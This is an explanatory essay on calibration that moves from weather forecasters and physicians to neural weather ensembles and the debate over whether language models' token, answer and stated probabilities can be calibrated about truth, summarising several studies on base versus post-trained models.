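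Physicians usually learn less about outcomes than weather forecasters do. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia was more likely. A forecaster can check a rain gauge whatever the forecast was, but a doctor who sends a patient home without an X-ray may never learn whether the patient had pneumonia.

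Missing X-rays can't be the whole explanation, though. Without them, doctors can miss their mistakes about patients they thought were healthy, but the doctors in the clinic overestimated, and X-rays of suspected cases should reveal that. Even a doctor who sees many clear X-rays has to write down the estimates and count the results to discover that "80%" should have been much lower. Doctors also have a reason to estimate high, since missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The study doesn't establish which of these explanations is right.

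### The Weather Channel's 20%

The Weather Channel forecast the same event as the Weather Service, with the same gauges and equally quick outcomes, but some of its probabilities were far off. Bickel and Kim collected 169,163 of its forecasts for 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. Its same-day forecasts were well calibrated when they gave a chance of rain between 40% and 90%. But it rained after only 5.5% of the 4,930 same-day forecasts that gave a 20% chance.

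The popular explanation is commercial. In a passage from *The Signal and the Noise* that Econlib quotes, Nate Silver writes that the Weather Channel deliberately overstated low chances of rain. Viewers curse a forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic, but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Silver quotes Bruce Rose of the channel as saying that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble".

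Bickel and Kim, whom Rose also helped to understand the channel's procedures, blame the editing software. Forecasters edited a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that fitted the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the program apparently treated all low probabilities as nearly equivalent.

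The two explanations are compatible, because a company that benefits from overstating rain has little reason to repair software that overstates it. But the later data don't fit a constant commercial motive very well. The channel's average forecast for three days ahead was three points too high in the first study and two to three points too low in 2008–2010, though the pressure from viewers had presumably not reversed. These figures are averages over all forecasts, so the channel could still have been overstating low chances of rain.

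There is firmer evidence that concern for the audience led The Weather Channel to avoid forecasts of 50%. Bickel and colleagues report that it did so because it believed viewers would take 50% to mean that the forecaster didn't know. Where it rains on about one day in five, a 50% forecast is a strong warning. In the earlier study, the channel gave a 60% chance 4,082 times for eight days ahead, and a 50% chance only 95 times. These long-range numbers came from computer guidance that staff rarely edited. At nine days, forecasts ran from 0% to 60%, but the frequency of rain varied only between 12% and 32%. At both eight and nine days, the average rate of rain alone would have been a better forecast than the channel's.

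### What feedback and training do

Even a forecaster who reasons perfectly may need to see outcomes to be calibrated. Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. Without seeing any results, the forecaster should give heads a 50% chance on every toss. But in a hundred tosses, heads will come up about 20 times or about 80 times, so the forecaster knows in advance that the record will look miscalibrated. If the forecaster sees each result before making the next forecast, a few tosses are enough to learn which way the coin is bent and move the forecasts towards 20% or 80%.

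Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) give the general condition in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. If the order of a set of events makes no difference, a forecaster who gets no feedback expects to be calibrated only if he or she regards the events as independent. The tosses of the bent coin aren't independent in this sense, because they all depend on the same unknown bias. The same is true of a hundred questions about an economy that may be entering a recession.

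Training can improve ordinary people's calibration, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) taught volunteers to give calibrated probabilities, and three sessions produced the same pattern of learning as a longer course. The volunteers improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of them already used probabilities appropriately on some tasks before the training.

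Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues later tested training on real forecasts in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events with fixed deadlines, and the researchers graded these forecasts with the Brier score. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Others worked in teams and could discuss their reasons. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. The course, the teamwork and the elite teams were all associated with better calibration and better resolution.

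People were randomly assigned to take the course, so it very likely caused the improvement among those who took it. The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret because they were already the best performers before they joined an elite team. Their success shows that people can be well calibrated about events much less repetitive than rain, but it doesn't show that the same training would turn anyone into a superforecaster.

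### From simulations to a percentage

A modern rain forecast usually starts from a set of simulations called an ensemble. A weather centre first combines measurements from satellites, balloons and ground stations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The estimate is slightly wrong everywhere, and small errors grow, so the centre makes perhaps 50 versions whose differences roughly match the uncertainty in the estimate. It then runs a physical model from each version to simulate the next several days. If 35 of the 50 simulations show rain in a certain place on Friday afternoon, the raw forecast is 70%.

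The share of simulations that show rain is often a poor estimate of the probability of rain. All the simulations use the same imperfect model, so their results may be closer to one another than to the actual weather. The model also computes average rain over a square several kilometres wide, while the forecast is for at least 0.01 inch in one gauge. Forecasters therefore recalibrate the share by comparing past ensembles with the weather that followed. If 35 of 50 simulations show rain, but it rained on only 60% of the past days with about that many, the corrected forecast is 60% rather than 70%.

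Temperature and pressure need different tests, because they have no yes-or-no outcome. If the ensemble is calibrated, the real temperature should look like one more simulation. Sorting 50 simulated temperatures creates 51 positions where the real one could fall, each with a probability of about 2%. A chart of how often each position occurs is called a rank histogram, and for a calibrated ensemble it is flat. *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) explains two common failures: the chart is U-shaped if the ensemble is too narrow, because the truth often falls near or beyond its edges, and n-shaped if the ensemble is too wide. The people in the 1982 review whose 98% ranges missed so often had also made their ranges too narrow.

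Another test compares the spread of the ensemble with the error of its average. Suppose the truth and each of the $M$ simulations vary independently around the same mean with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of the simulations has variance $\sigma^2/M$, so its squared error is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/M)$ in expectation. The ratio

$$\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error of the average}} \times \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}$$

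is then 1. A value below 1 means that the ensemble is too narrow. The correction factor is about 1.10 for five simulations and 1.01 for 50.

### Neural networks trained on the weather

In the last few years, developers have built ensembles that use a neural network instead of a physical model. The network learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, without being given the equations of motion. Whether the ensemble is calibrated depends heavily on the quantity the network is trained to minimize.

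Suppose that in some situation tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 10°C or 14°C. A network trained to minimize squared error should predict 12°C, a temperature that never occurs. Developers who want a realistic ensemble can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead. For members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an observed value $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lvert x_i - y\rvert - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\lvert x_i - x_j\rvert .$$

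The first part of the score penalizes distance from the truth, and the second rewards spread among the ensemble members. Lower scores are better. If the temperature turns out to be either 10°C or 14°C, two members at 12°C score 2, while one at 10°C and one at 14°C score 1. The score equals the Brier score for the event "no warmer than $z$", added up over every temperature $z$, so it is proper for the same reason. The AIFS ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), in operation since July 2025, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 were each trained on a version of this score.

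Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Each new sample of noise produces another member of the ensemble. *GenCast* (2023) compares it with ENS, ECMWF's physical ensemble. GenCast's ratio of spread to error was close to 1 from two or three days ahead, and its rank histograms became very flat between one and three days ahead, in most cases flatter than those of ENS. The ratio for ENS was also close to 1 for most variables, but its spread was somewhat too narrow for a few, including temperature near the ground.

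The same tests included an ensemble made by varying the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier network trained on squared error. That ensemble was much worse calibrated than GenCast. Both networks learned from records of past weather, so the comparison suggests that data alone aren't enough and that the training has to reward a realistic spread of forecasts.

*FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that, in tests on 2020 weather, its 50-member ensemble was too wide at six hours and too narrow at 24 hours, after which the rank histograms gradually flattened. Its temperature forecasts were also slightly biased. GenCast was also too wide at short range, as its developers expected. The simulations start from deliberately varied conditions, but the test compares them with a single best estimate that is treated as error-free.

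Two other networks were miscalibrated in different ways. StormCast simulates storms at a scale of kilometres and, like GenCast, is a diffusion model. *Kilometer-Scale Convection Allowing Model Emulation using Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) reports that its five-member ensemble was too narrow, and suggests adding uncertainty about the starting conditions. SeaDiffusion, an ocean model, had a ratio close to 1 for sea temperature and sea level, but its rank histograms were lopsided because it predicted seas that were too warm during the long La Niña from 2021 to 2023. SEAS5, ECMWF's physical model for seasonal forecasts, also predicted seas that were too warm in that period. An ensemble can have the right width but be centred on the wrong values, and one unusual event lasting more than a year can dominate such a short record.

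Such tests usually compare forecasts with a reconstruction like ERA5, which ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physical model. The networks also learn from these reconstructions, so their training data includes physics even if their code has none. GenCast's calibration charts cover ten variables, but not rainfall. They also average over the globe, so an error in one region can cancel an opposite error elsewhere. Even so, by learning from a record of past weather, GenCast became about as well calibrated as the best physical ensemble.

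### Which conditions are needed

A forecaster can be calibrated only for a clearly defined event. It rained in about 22% of the twelve-hour periods covered by the 2008–2010 forecasts and on about 31% of full days, so a forecaster calibrated for one would be off by about nine percentage points on average for the other. Feedback won't help if the forecaster and the record keeper are using different periods.

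Becoming calibrated also requires outcomes, unless the forecaster already knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Forecasters who get the result the next day can correct themselves sooner, but slower outcomes also work, and a neural network can learn from weather that is forty years old. Someone else can also use the outcomes to correct the forecasts, even if the forecaster never sees them. Anyone with Bickel and Kim's records could have read the Weather Channel's 20% as 5.5%, as long as the channel kept making the same error.

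Outcomes improve calibration only if they are used to adjust forecasts. A person can study past mistakes, a training procedure can adjust a network, or a statistical correction can be applied at the end, and any one of these is enough. A proper score is valuable but not strictly necessary, because a later correction can repair forecasts from someone with bad incentives. It matters most in training a network, where the score converts outcomes into adjustments.

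Checking calibration precisely requires many similar cases, which are also very helpful for learning it. Learning does require some resemblance between the old cases and the new ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers lost their improvement on some new tasks, and the ocean models missed an unusual La Niña. A forecaster may still be calibrated on unfamiliar questions, but its record on familiar ones is weak evidence for that.

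In pretraining, a language model makes trillions of predictions, and each is immediately checked against the outcome and scored with a proper scoring rule. But the model is predicting the next token, not whether a statement is true.

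## The argument that language models have no truth signal

Some critics conclude that a language model's probabilities can't be about truth, because pretraining only ever checks them against the next token. The full argument has five steps:

1. A predictor is calibrated about events only if its probabilities match how often the events occur.
2. A predictor can achieve this match only if outcomes correct it, or if it models the process that produces the outcomes.
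3. Pretraining corrects a language model only by the text that came next.
4. How often people write something differs from how often it is true.
5. A language model's probabilities therefore describe text, and nothing ties them to truth.

Step 1 defines calibration, so the dispute is about the other four steps. Step 5 is the conclusion, but it also assumes that no later training or use provides information about outcomes.

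### Form, meaning and indifference to truth

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a program trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, which is what the speaker wants to communicate. They argue that no amount of training data is enough to learn that relation if the data contains only form.

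In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one person's replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear chases the other islander and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus doesn't know what she means. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants do far better, though that alone doesn't prove they have learned meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

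Calibration is different from understanding. Suppose one islander telegraphs every evening whether it has rained. If the message "rain" arrives on 70% of the evenings when the octopus gives it a 70% probability, and the islander reports accurately, the octopus is a calibrated rain forecaster. Someone who knows English could use its forecasts, even though the octopus doesn't know what rain is.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that a language model's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. Their reason is that the model's main goal, so far as it has one, is to produce human-like text. They reject the words "lie" and "hallucination" for its false statements because both imply some concern with truth. They are more tentative about whether ChatGPT also misleads people about its aims, because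 that would require it to have intentions.

*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article in Scientific American, contrasts ChatGPT with eyesight, which is usually reliable because it is connected to the world. ChatGPT's effort to sound good, according to the article, is "never directly tied to the world".

But a predictor can be indifferent to truth and still be calibrated. The software that corrects a weather centre's raw ensemble forecasts has no concern for truth, yet rain may fall on 60% of the days when the software gives a 60% chance of rain. An indirect connection to the world, through text, might also be enough for calibration. Hicks and colleagues give a good reason not to trust a statement just because it sounds sincere, but we can't infer from their argument how large a model's calibration error will be.

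### Three tasks and one coin

Wagner and Abend make a more precise argument about probabilities. They distinguish three tasks that researchers often treat as one: estimating the distribution of text, predicting the best response, and estimating the probability of an event. Each task has a different ideal output. Consider again the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and suppose that 75% of the texts describing its tosses report heads.

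| Task | Ideal output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the distribution of text | "Heads" 75% of the time | This matches what people write |
| Predict the best response | "Heads" every time | Saying "tails" would lower the expected accuracy |
| Estimate the probability of the event | 60% | This is how often the coin lands heads |

The 75% figure is invented, but Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models favor heads even when the prompt says the coin is fair. One set of token probabilities can't be ideal for all three tasks.

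Small changes in a prompt can change the task. If a text breaks off after "The keys to the cabinet", a good text model should give "are" a probability equal to how often it comes next in such texts. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the correct answer is "are", and the model should give it a probability close to 1. Wagner and Abend argue that we should expect this gap between the two probabilities, which some researchers have treated as a defect in the model.

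They also analyze what happens when the writer of a text hasn't seen the outcome. Let $b$ be the writer's beliefs, and let $f$ be a way of turning beliefs into a reply, such as always naming the likeliest outcome. The probability that the text names outcome $y$ is then

$$\sum_f p(f)\,\Pr(f(b) = y).$$

The share of predictions that name an outcome equals that outcome's probability if writers estimate the probability correctly and name each outcome in proportion to their estimates. Writers who want to be right will name the favorite more often than that. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election and every columnist knows it. If four in five columnists name the favorite and the fifth picks at random according to the odds, the favorite appears in $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 92\%$ of the predictions. But over many such elections, the favorite wins only 60% of the time,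 and the next day's papers report those results. A model that learns from the predictions will therefore be overconfident even if it reproduces them perfectly, but one that learns from the results need not be.

Wagner and Abend propose that the model write the probability in its reply, either as a number or in words such as "probably A but maybe B". They call this second-order prediction. If developers score the written probability for the 60% coin with the Brier score, "60%" has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for "100%". The model can then put all its token probability on its best reply without harm, because that reply states the correct probability.

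The abstract that the machine-learning conference ICML lists under the title *Position* calls this "the only theoretically sound method". The May 2026 preprint makes a weaker claim, with an exception for a separate probability estimator trained for the purpose, which would presumably cover a probe.

Having a model write out a probability removes the incentive to name only the most likely outcome, but it doesn't make the estimate correct. Wagner and Abend accept that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated. They attribute this to limited knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. Removing biases from token probabilities, by contrast, would require different data or a different loss. They also suggest having the language model build an explicit statistical model of the question before it gives a number.

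They go further and call it a category error to expect a question-answering model's token probabilities to match its accuracy. Their account explains why those probabilities are often too high. But people can still test whether the probabilities predict how often answers are right, whatever the developers trained the model to do.

### Odds stated in the prompt

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested token probabilities on prompts that contained the correct odds. In one prompt, someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the color. The correct probability of "red" is 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

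The tests covered twelve models. Eight were available as both base models and chat versions, and the other four were OpenAI chat models. The tests included about 165,000 color problems, 33,600 short stories with the same kind of odds, and 4,500 prompts to pick a random whole number from a short range.

The researchers measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. When a model puts all its probability on the two colors, this distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times the error in either color's probability, so the published scores can be converted into percentage points.

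| Forecaster, color problems | Distance | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the more numerous color | 0.15 | 11 points |
| Random probabilities between about 27% and 73% | 0.27 | 19 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 21 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 28 points |
| Always 100% on the more numerous color | 0.47 | 33 points |

GPT-3.5 scored best of the twelve models, but still worse than random moderate guesses. On the short stories, no chat model beat always putting 100% on the more numerous option. The OpenAI models put much of their probability on other words there, which also worsened their scores.

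The order of the colors also affected the answers. With 51 purple and 98 white items, GPT-4o-mini gave purple, which was listed first, a probability of 99.8% instead of the correct 34%. When white was listed first, GPT-4o-mini tended to favor the more numerous color. GPT-4o gave purple 24.5% in the same example, so its errors weren't always large.

The results for base models matter most for the argument, because step 3 is about pretraining. On the color problems, the base models put only 30 to 54% of their probability on the two colors, which makes their scores hard to interpret. On the random numbers, they put 82 to 96% on valid answers and did much better than the post-trained chat versions, with distances of 0.13 to 0.21 compared with 0.22 to 0.71. The base models gave their most likely number 28% of the probability on average, close to the ideal of 23%, while the chat versions gave theirs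 66%.

The concentration on one answer that Wagner and Abend describe therefore appeared mainly in the chat versions. Lovering and colleagues had told these models to produce tokens with probabilities that matched the numbers in the prompt, rather than to give their best guess. The base models weren't told to match the probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

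The frequency of numbers in ordinary text may also matter. For base models on the color problems, calibration was worse when the two numbers differed more in frequency, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. This appears to support step 4, but there is another possible explanation. Small numbers are generally more common in text, so a large difference in frequency often means uneven odds, and a model that divides its probability fairly evenly does worst when the odds are uneven. The OpenAI models usually favored the larger number, and the correlation was negative for all four, as this explanation would predict.

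A person or model that fails to produce outcomes in the right proportions may still know the odds. Lovering and colleagues also asked ten people and three OpenAI models to produce random sequences of heads and tails in a game against a program that tried to predict them. Of the computer-generated sequences, 98% passed a statistical test for randomness, compared with 19 to 43% of the models' sequences and only 7% of the people's. The people had technical backgrounds and presumably knew the odds of a fair coin.

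The experiment is therefore strong evidence against reading a chat model's token probability as the chance of an event, but weak evidence that models lack a truth signal, because the true odds were in the prompt. It also tested no model newer than August 2024.

### Calibration without correction

Step 2 is false if it is about calibration alone. Suppose an examiner tosses a fair coin before each question to decide whether to ask "Is this statement true?" or "Is this statement false?" Someone who gives "yes" a 50% probability every time will be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject or ever seeing an answer. A person who copies a good weather service's forecasts will also be calibrated, and useful, without ever checking whether it rained.

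The first of these forecasters has no resolution, and the second relies on someone else who used outcomes. A more defensible version of step 2 is that, without any information about outcomes, a predictor can be both calibrated and informative only by luck. That information doesn't have to come from corrections to the predictor's own forecasts.

Calibration is a relation between probabilities and outcomes, so researchers can measure it without knowing where the probabilities came from. An argument about training can give us reason to expect poor calibration, but we still have to measure it. Researchers have found some base models to be well calibrated on questions with short answers.

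### When the next text records the outcome

Step 3 is true of pretraining, but it overstates the difference between text and outcomes. A weather forecaster usually learns the outcome from a record, such as "0.4 inch" on a screen, and relies on the people and instruments that produced it. A language model that predicts the same record in a weather archive receives the same correction.

Much other text records outcomes, including sports results, court judgments and laboratory reports. Wagner and Abend accept that the text distribution would match the event distribution if writers saw every outcome and reported it faithfully, but they object that ordinary training text rarely meets this condition. A weather service chooses and checks its gauges, but nobody checks most of the internet this way.

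Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on Java programs, with no data from running them, can't learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code contains unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret them.

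That reply is less convincing for calibration than for meaning. If a test states that adding 2 and 3 should return 5, a model lowers its loss by predicting "5", even if nobody has told it what a test is. If the programmer wrote the test correctly, the model is corrected by a true statement about what the program does.

### What people write and what is true

Reporting bias is the tendency of writers to mention some facts more often than others, regardless of how common those facts are. Paik and colleagues (2021), whom Wagner and Abend cite, found that language models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs as another case where how often people write about something may not match how common it is.

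But how often a word appears depends on the text before it. Suppose that out of 1,000 sentences about bananas, 30 call the banana green, 20 call it yellow and the rest don't mention color. A model choosing between the two colors to continue such a sentence should give green 60%. In answer keys to quiz questions about the color of a ripe banana, however, the answer is nearly always "yellow". The same model can give green 60% in the first context and almost 0% in the second, and both probabilities match how often the word appears there.

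An exam question is usually followed by the right answer, so in this context a probability about text is also nearly a probability about truth. Consider all the occasions on which a model gives an answer a probability of $p$, and suppose that this answer does come next on a share $p$ of them. Whether the answer comes next and whether it is correct can differ only if the text is wrong. So

$$\lvert \Pr(\text{answer is correct}) - p \rvert \le \Pr(\text{text is wrong}).$$

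If a model's answers given 70% confidence match the answer key 70% of the time, and the key is wrong on 3% of those questions, then between 67% and 73% of the answers are correct. The error rate has to be measured on those same questions, because answer keys may be less reliable for harder questions.

The flat Earth is the opposite case. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 10% believed that the Earth is flat and another 10% weren't sure. A model that answered in these proportions would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Its 10% would match the share of adults who believe this, but would be ten points too high as a probability that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not copy the survey. They would also prefer a single reply that describes the disagreement, because a randomly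 drawn opinion hides the others.

Even a distorted frequency can carry information about truth. Wagner and Abend point out that the majority of many independent judges can be much more reliable than any one of them. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. An answer found in 60% of texts may therefore deserve far more than 60% confidence. Writers copy from one another, so real texts are less informative than independent judgments, but graded questions would show how much to adjust the figure. Step 4 is true of much writing, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are unrelated to truth.

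### Outcomes after pretraining

The conclusion in step 5 would need another premise to cover today's assistants, because post-training can use graded answers as well as text. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They accept that a system trained on reading-comprehension tests might learn some aspects of meaning, since the tests specify how questions relate to answers. Rewards for checkable answers, such as solutions to math problems, are a more direct signal about truth.

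Rewarding a language model for correct answers gives it a truth signal but doesn't necessarily improve every measure of its confidence. The reward can teach the model which answer to give while pushing that answer's probability towards 1. A model that becomes right on 70% of a group of questions but gives each answer a probability of 99% has learned about truth but is badly calibrated. Miscalibration therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a truth signal. Developers can address miscalibration by scoring the model's stated probabilities against whether its answers are correct.

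### The argument applied to each kind of confidence

For base models' token probabilities, step 4 fails wherever the text that follows a prompt is usually correct, as it is after an exam question. It holds for ordinary descriptions and for questions on which people often repeat mistakes. For chat models' token probabilities, the conclusion is often right but the reasoning is wrong. In the marble problems, the models were given the odds and still put too much probability on one color.

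Using answer probability removes errors caused by the choice between wordings such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". But it still reflects any bias in how often people report each outcome, and training that rewards the best reply can concentrate the probability on fewer answers. Wei and colleagues' test of o1-preview showed that these problems don't always make answer probability useless.

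The argument is strongest for the confidence stated by a model with only pretraining. Its percentages follow what people write, and people who write "I'm 95% sure" may be right much less than 95% of the time. Step 5 fails if later training scores the stated percentage by whether the answer was correct, because that training directly corrects the number the user reads.

A probe gets its truth signal from the graded answers that researchers fit it to, so step 3 doesn't apply to it. Its estimates may still depend on what the model learned in pretraining. If the activations contained no information about which answers were right, a well-fitted probe would give every question the average accuracy. It would be calibrated on similar questions but have no resolution. A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions is therefore evidence that the activations carry some information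 related to truth.

The argument does show that pretraining gives no general guarantee of calibration about the world. On questions that most writers get wrong, a model that predicts their text more accurately will give more probability to the wrong answer. Training on graded answers can correct this only if the people or programs that grade them are more reliable than the text.

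## How predicting text can give calibrated answers, and how later training undoes it

Exam questions are the most favorable case for a model that learns from text, because the text that follows them is usually the right answer. Pretraining minimizes log loss, a proper scoring rule, on the next token. Suppose a model gives certain tokens a probability of 70%, but they come next only 60% of the time. Its average loss on whether those tokens appear is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. If training removes errors like this one, the model becomes calibrated about the next token. In a multiple-choice question, the next token is the letter of an answer, so the model would be calibrated about answers too.

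A low average loss doesn't guarantee calibration on every kind of question, though. Exams are a small part of the training text, so a model could be overconfident on chemistry exams and underconfident elsewhere, just as a constant forecast of 30% can be too low in winter and too high in summer. Researchers therefore have to measure whether base models are calibrated on exams.

### Lettered answers

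*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large test of calibration at the AI company Anthropic. The test used base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each question labelled its options with letters, and the probability the model assigned to each letter was its forecast. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of tests, and on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt began with five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable relation across the BIG-Bench tasks.

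These results depended on the format. The model had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise it would split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't help.

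A model can do well on ordinary multiple-choice questions by comparing the options with one another, but "none of the above" requires judging each option separately. Good calibration on ordinary questions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model can judge whether an answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues also showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

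OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training widely known. It has two calibration plots for the same subset of MMLU questions, one for GPT-4 after pretraining and one after post-training. Each plot groups the probabilities the model gave to all four options and compares them with how often those options were correct. The report describes the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and concludes that post-training hurt calibration significantly. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem the year before in an assistant trained from their own base models.

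### Models judging their own answers

The true-or-false format also works for open questions. Kadavath and colleagues had a model write an answer, then put that answer in a new prompt and measured the probability the model assigned to "True". Although this is a token probability, it can be read as the probability that the answer is correct, however the model worded it.

Without solved examples, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples they became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. The researchers suggest that a model has difficulty judging its own answers because it is likely to find its own wrong answers plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size classified smaller models' answers more easily.

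The researchers also trained a probe to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the probe, along with the whole model, to predict the share that were correct. The probe was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often badly calibrated on other tasks. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained probe had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Adding that task and two others to the training reduced the score to 0.108. The probe had resolution on several tasks it had never seen, but it needed graded examples from a new task to give calibrated percentages there.

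### Grouping replies by meaning

People rarely give an assistant lettered options, and a model that is calibrated about tokens isn't necessarily calibrated about whole answers. In a reply such as "The capital of France is Paris", most tokens are matters of grammar and only one or two name the city. Errors on those few tokens could cancel against opposite errors on the others, so the model could look calibrated on average over all tokens.

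Nakkiran and colleagues, who work at Apple, write the grouping of replies by meaning as a function $B$, which returns the group $B(x,z)$ for a question $x$ and a reply $z$. The answer probability of group $k$ is then

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The top group is the model's answer, and its total is the confidence that the researchers check against the reference answers. Nobody trains a base model to compute or report $\pi_x(k)$, so there is no obvious reason to expect this confidence to be calibrated.

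### The gain that training would find

The proposed explanation starts with a model whose answers are right only 60% of the time on questions where it gives them a 70% probability. Someone could improve this model without knowing the correct answer to any question. On each of these questions, they would multiply the probability of every reply that gives the model's answer by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers the answer's total probability from 70% to 60%.

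The adjustment makes the top answer's wordings less likely, which raises the loss by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where that answer is right. On the other 40% it makes the correct text more likely and lowers the loss by 0.288. The average change is

$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023,$$

the same saving as in the single-token example. A model whose training had already found every easy saving would have no such error left.

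The difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time and can't change the probability of a whole answer directly. Let $g$ be the chance that the reply will end up in the top group, given everything up to and including the next token. The adjusted probability of that token is then proportional to

$$p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 - 0.357\,g(z_{\le i})\bigr].$$

If the question is about the capital of France, starting the reply with "Paris" makes $g$ about 1, so the adjustment multiplies that token's weight by 0.643. Starting with "Lyon" makes $g$ about 0 and leaves the weight almost unchanged. Starting with "The" keeps $g$ at 0.7, so that token's probability is unchanged after rescaling. The model can therefore make the correction only if it can compute $g$ as it writes, including before the first token, when it must detect that this is a 70% question. Computing $g$ requires predicting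 the model's own answer but doesn't require having the right one.

Only one of the argument's three steps has a complete proof. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given grouping exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove that it is nearly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss by much.

The argument also depends on the assumption that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. The cited support is a proof of a weaker claim about idealized training: if small networks can represent an adjustment, that adjustment can't improve the best of a set of slightly larger networks. Real training doesn't find the best network, but the assumption is fairly modest because it rules out only easy improvements.

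The argument's remaining step is the claim that the adjustment is easy to learn whenever the model can predict its own answers. For this step, the paper proves that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from the old ones and $g$. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, which doesn't guarantee that it is easy to learn.

A ten-point error adds 0.023 to the loss per answer, while a five-point error adds only 0.005. Training can therefore lower the loss only slightly by correcting small errors, so the argument supports expecting approximate calibration at best.

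Image classifiers, like language models, train on log loss, but they are often overconfident. This is partly because their developers care about the number of classification errors and often continue training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

### More than 650 tests

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used math problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and factual questions from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples, with answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for the math problems, step-by-step reasoning.

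They drew 50 replies to each of up to 10,000 questions per set. They measured calibration with SmoothECE but fixed the smoothing width at 0.05 instead of having it set automatically, which brings the results closer to an ordinary calibration error with bins five points wide. An estimate from 50 replies is still rough for any single question, with a standard error of about six points when the true probability is 70%.

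| Model | Style of reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Well calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base | Full sentence | Well calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base | Step by step | Underconfident on both sets of math problems |
| Post-trained | Word, phrase or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
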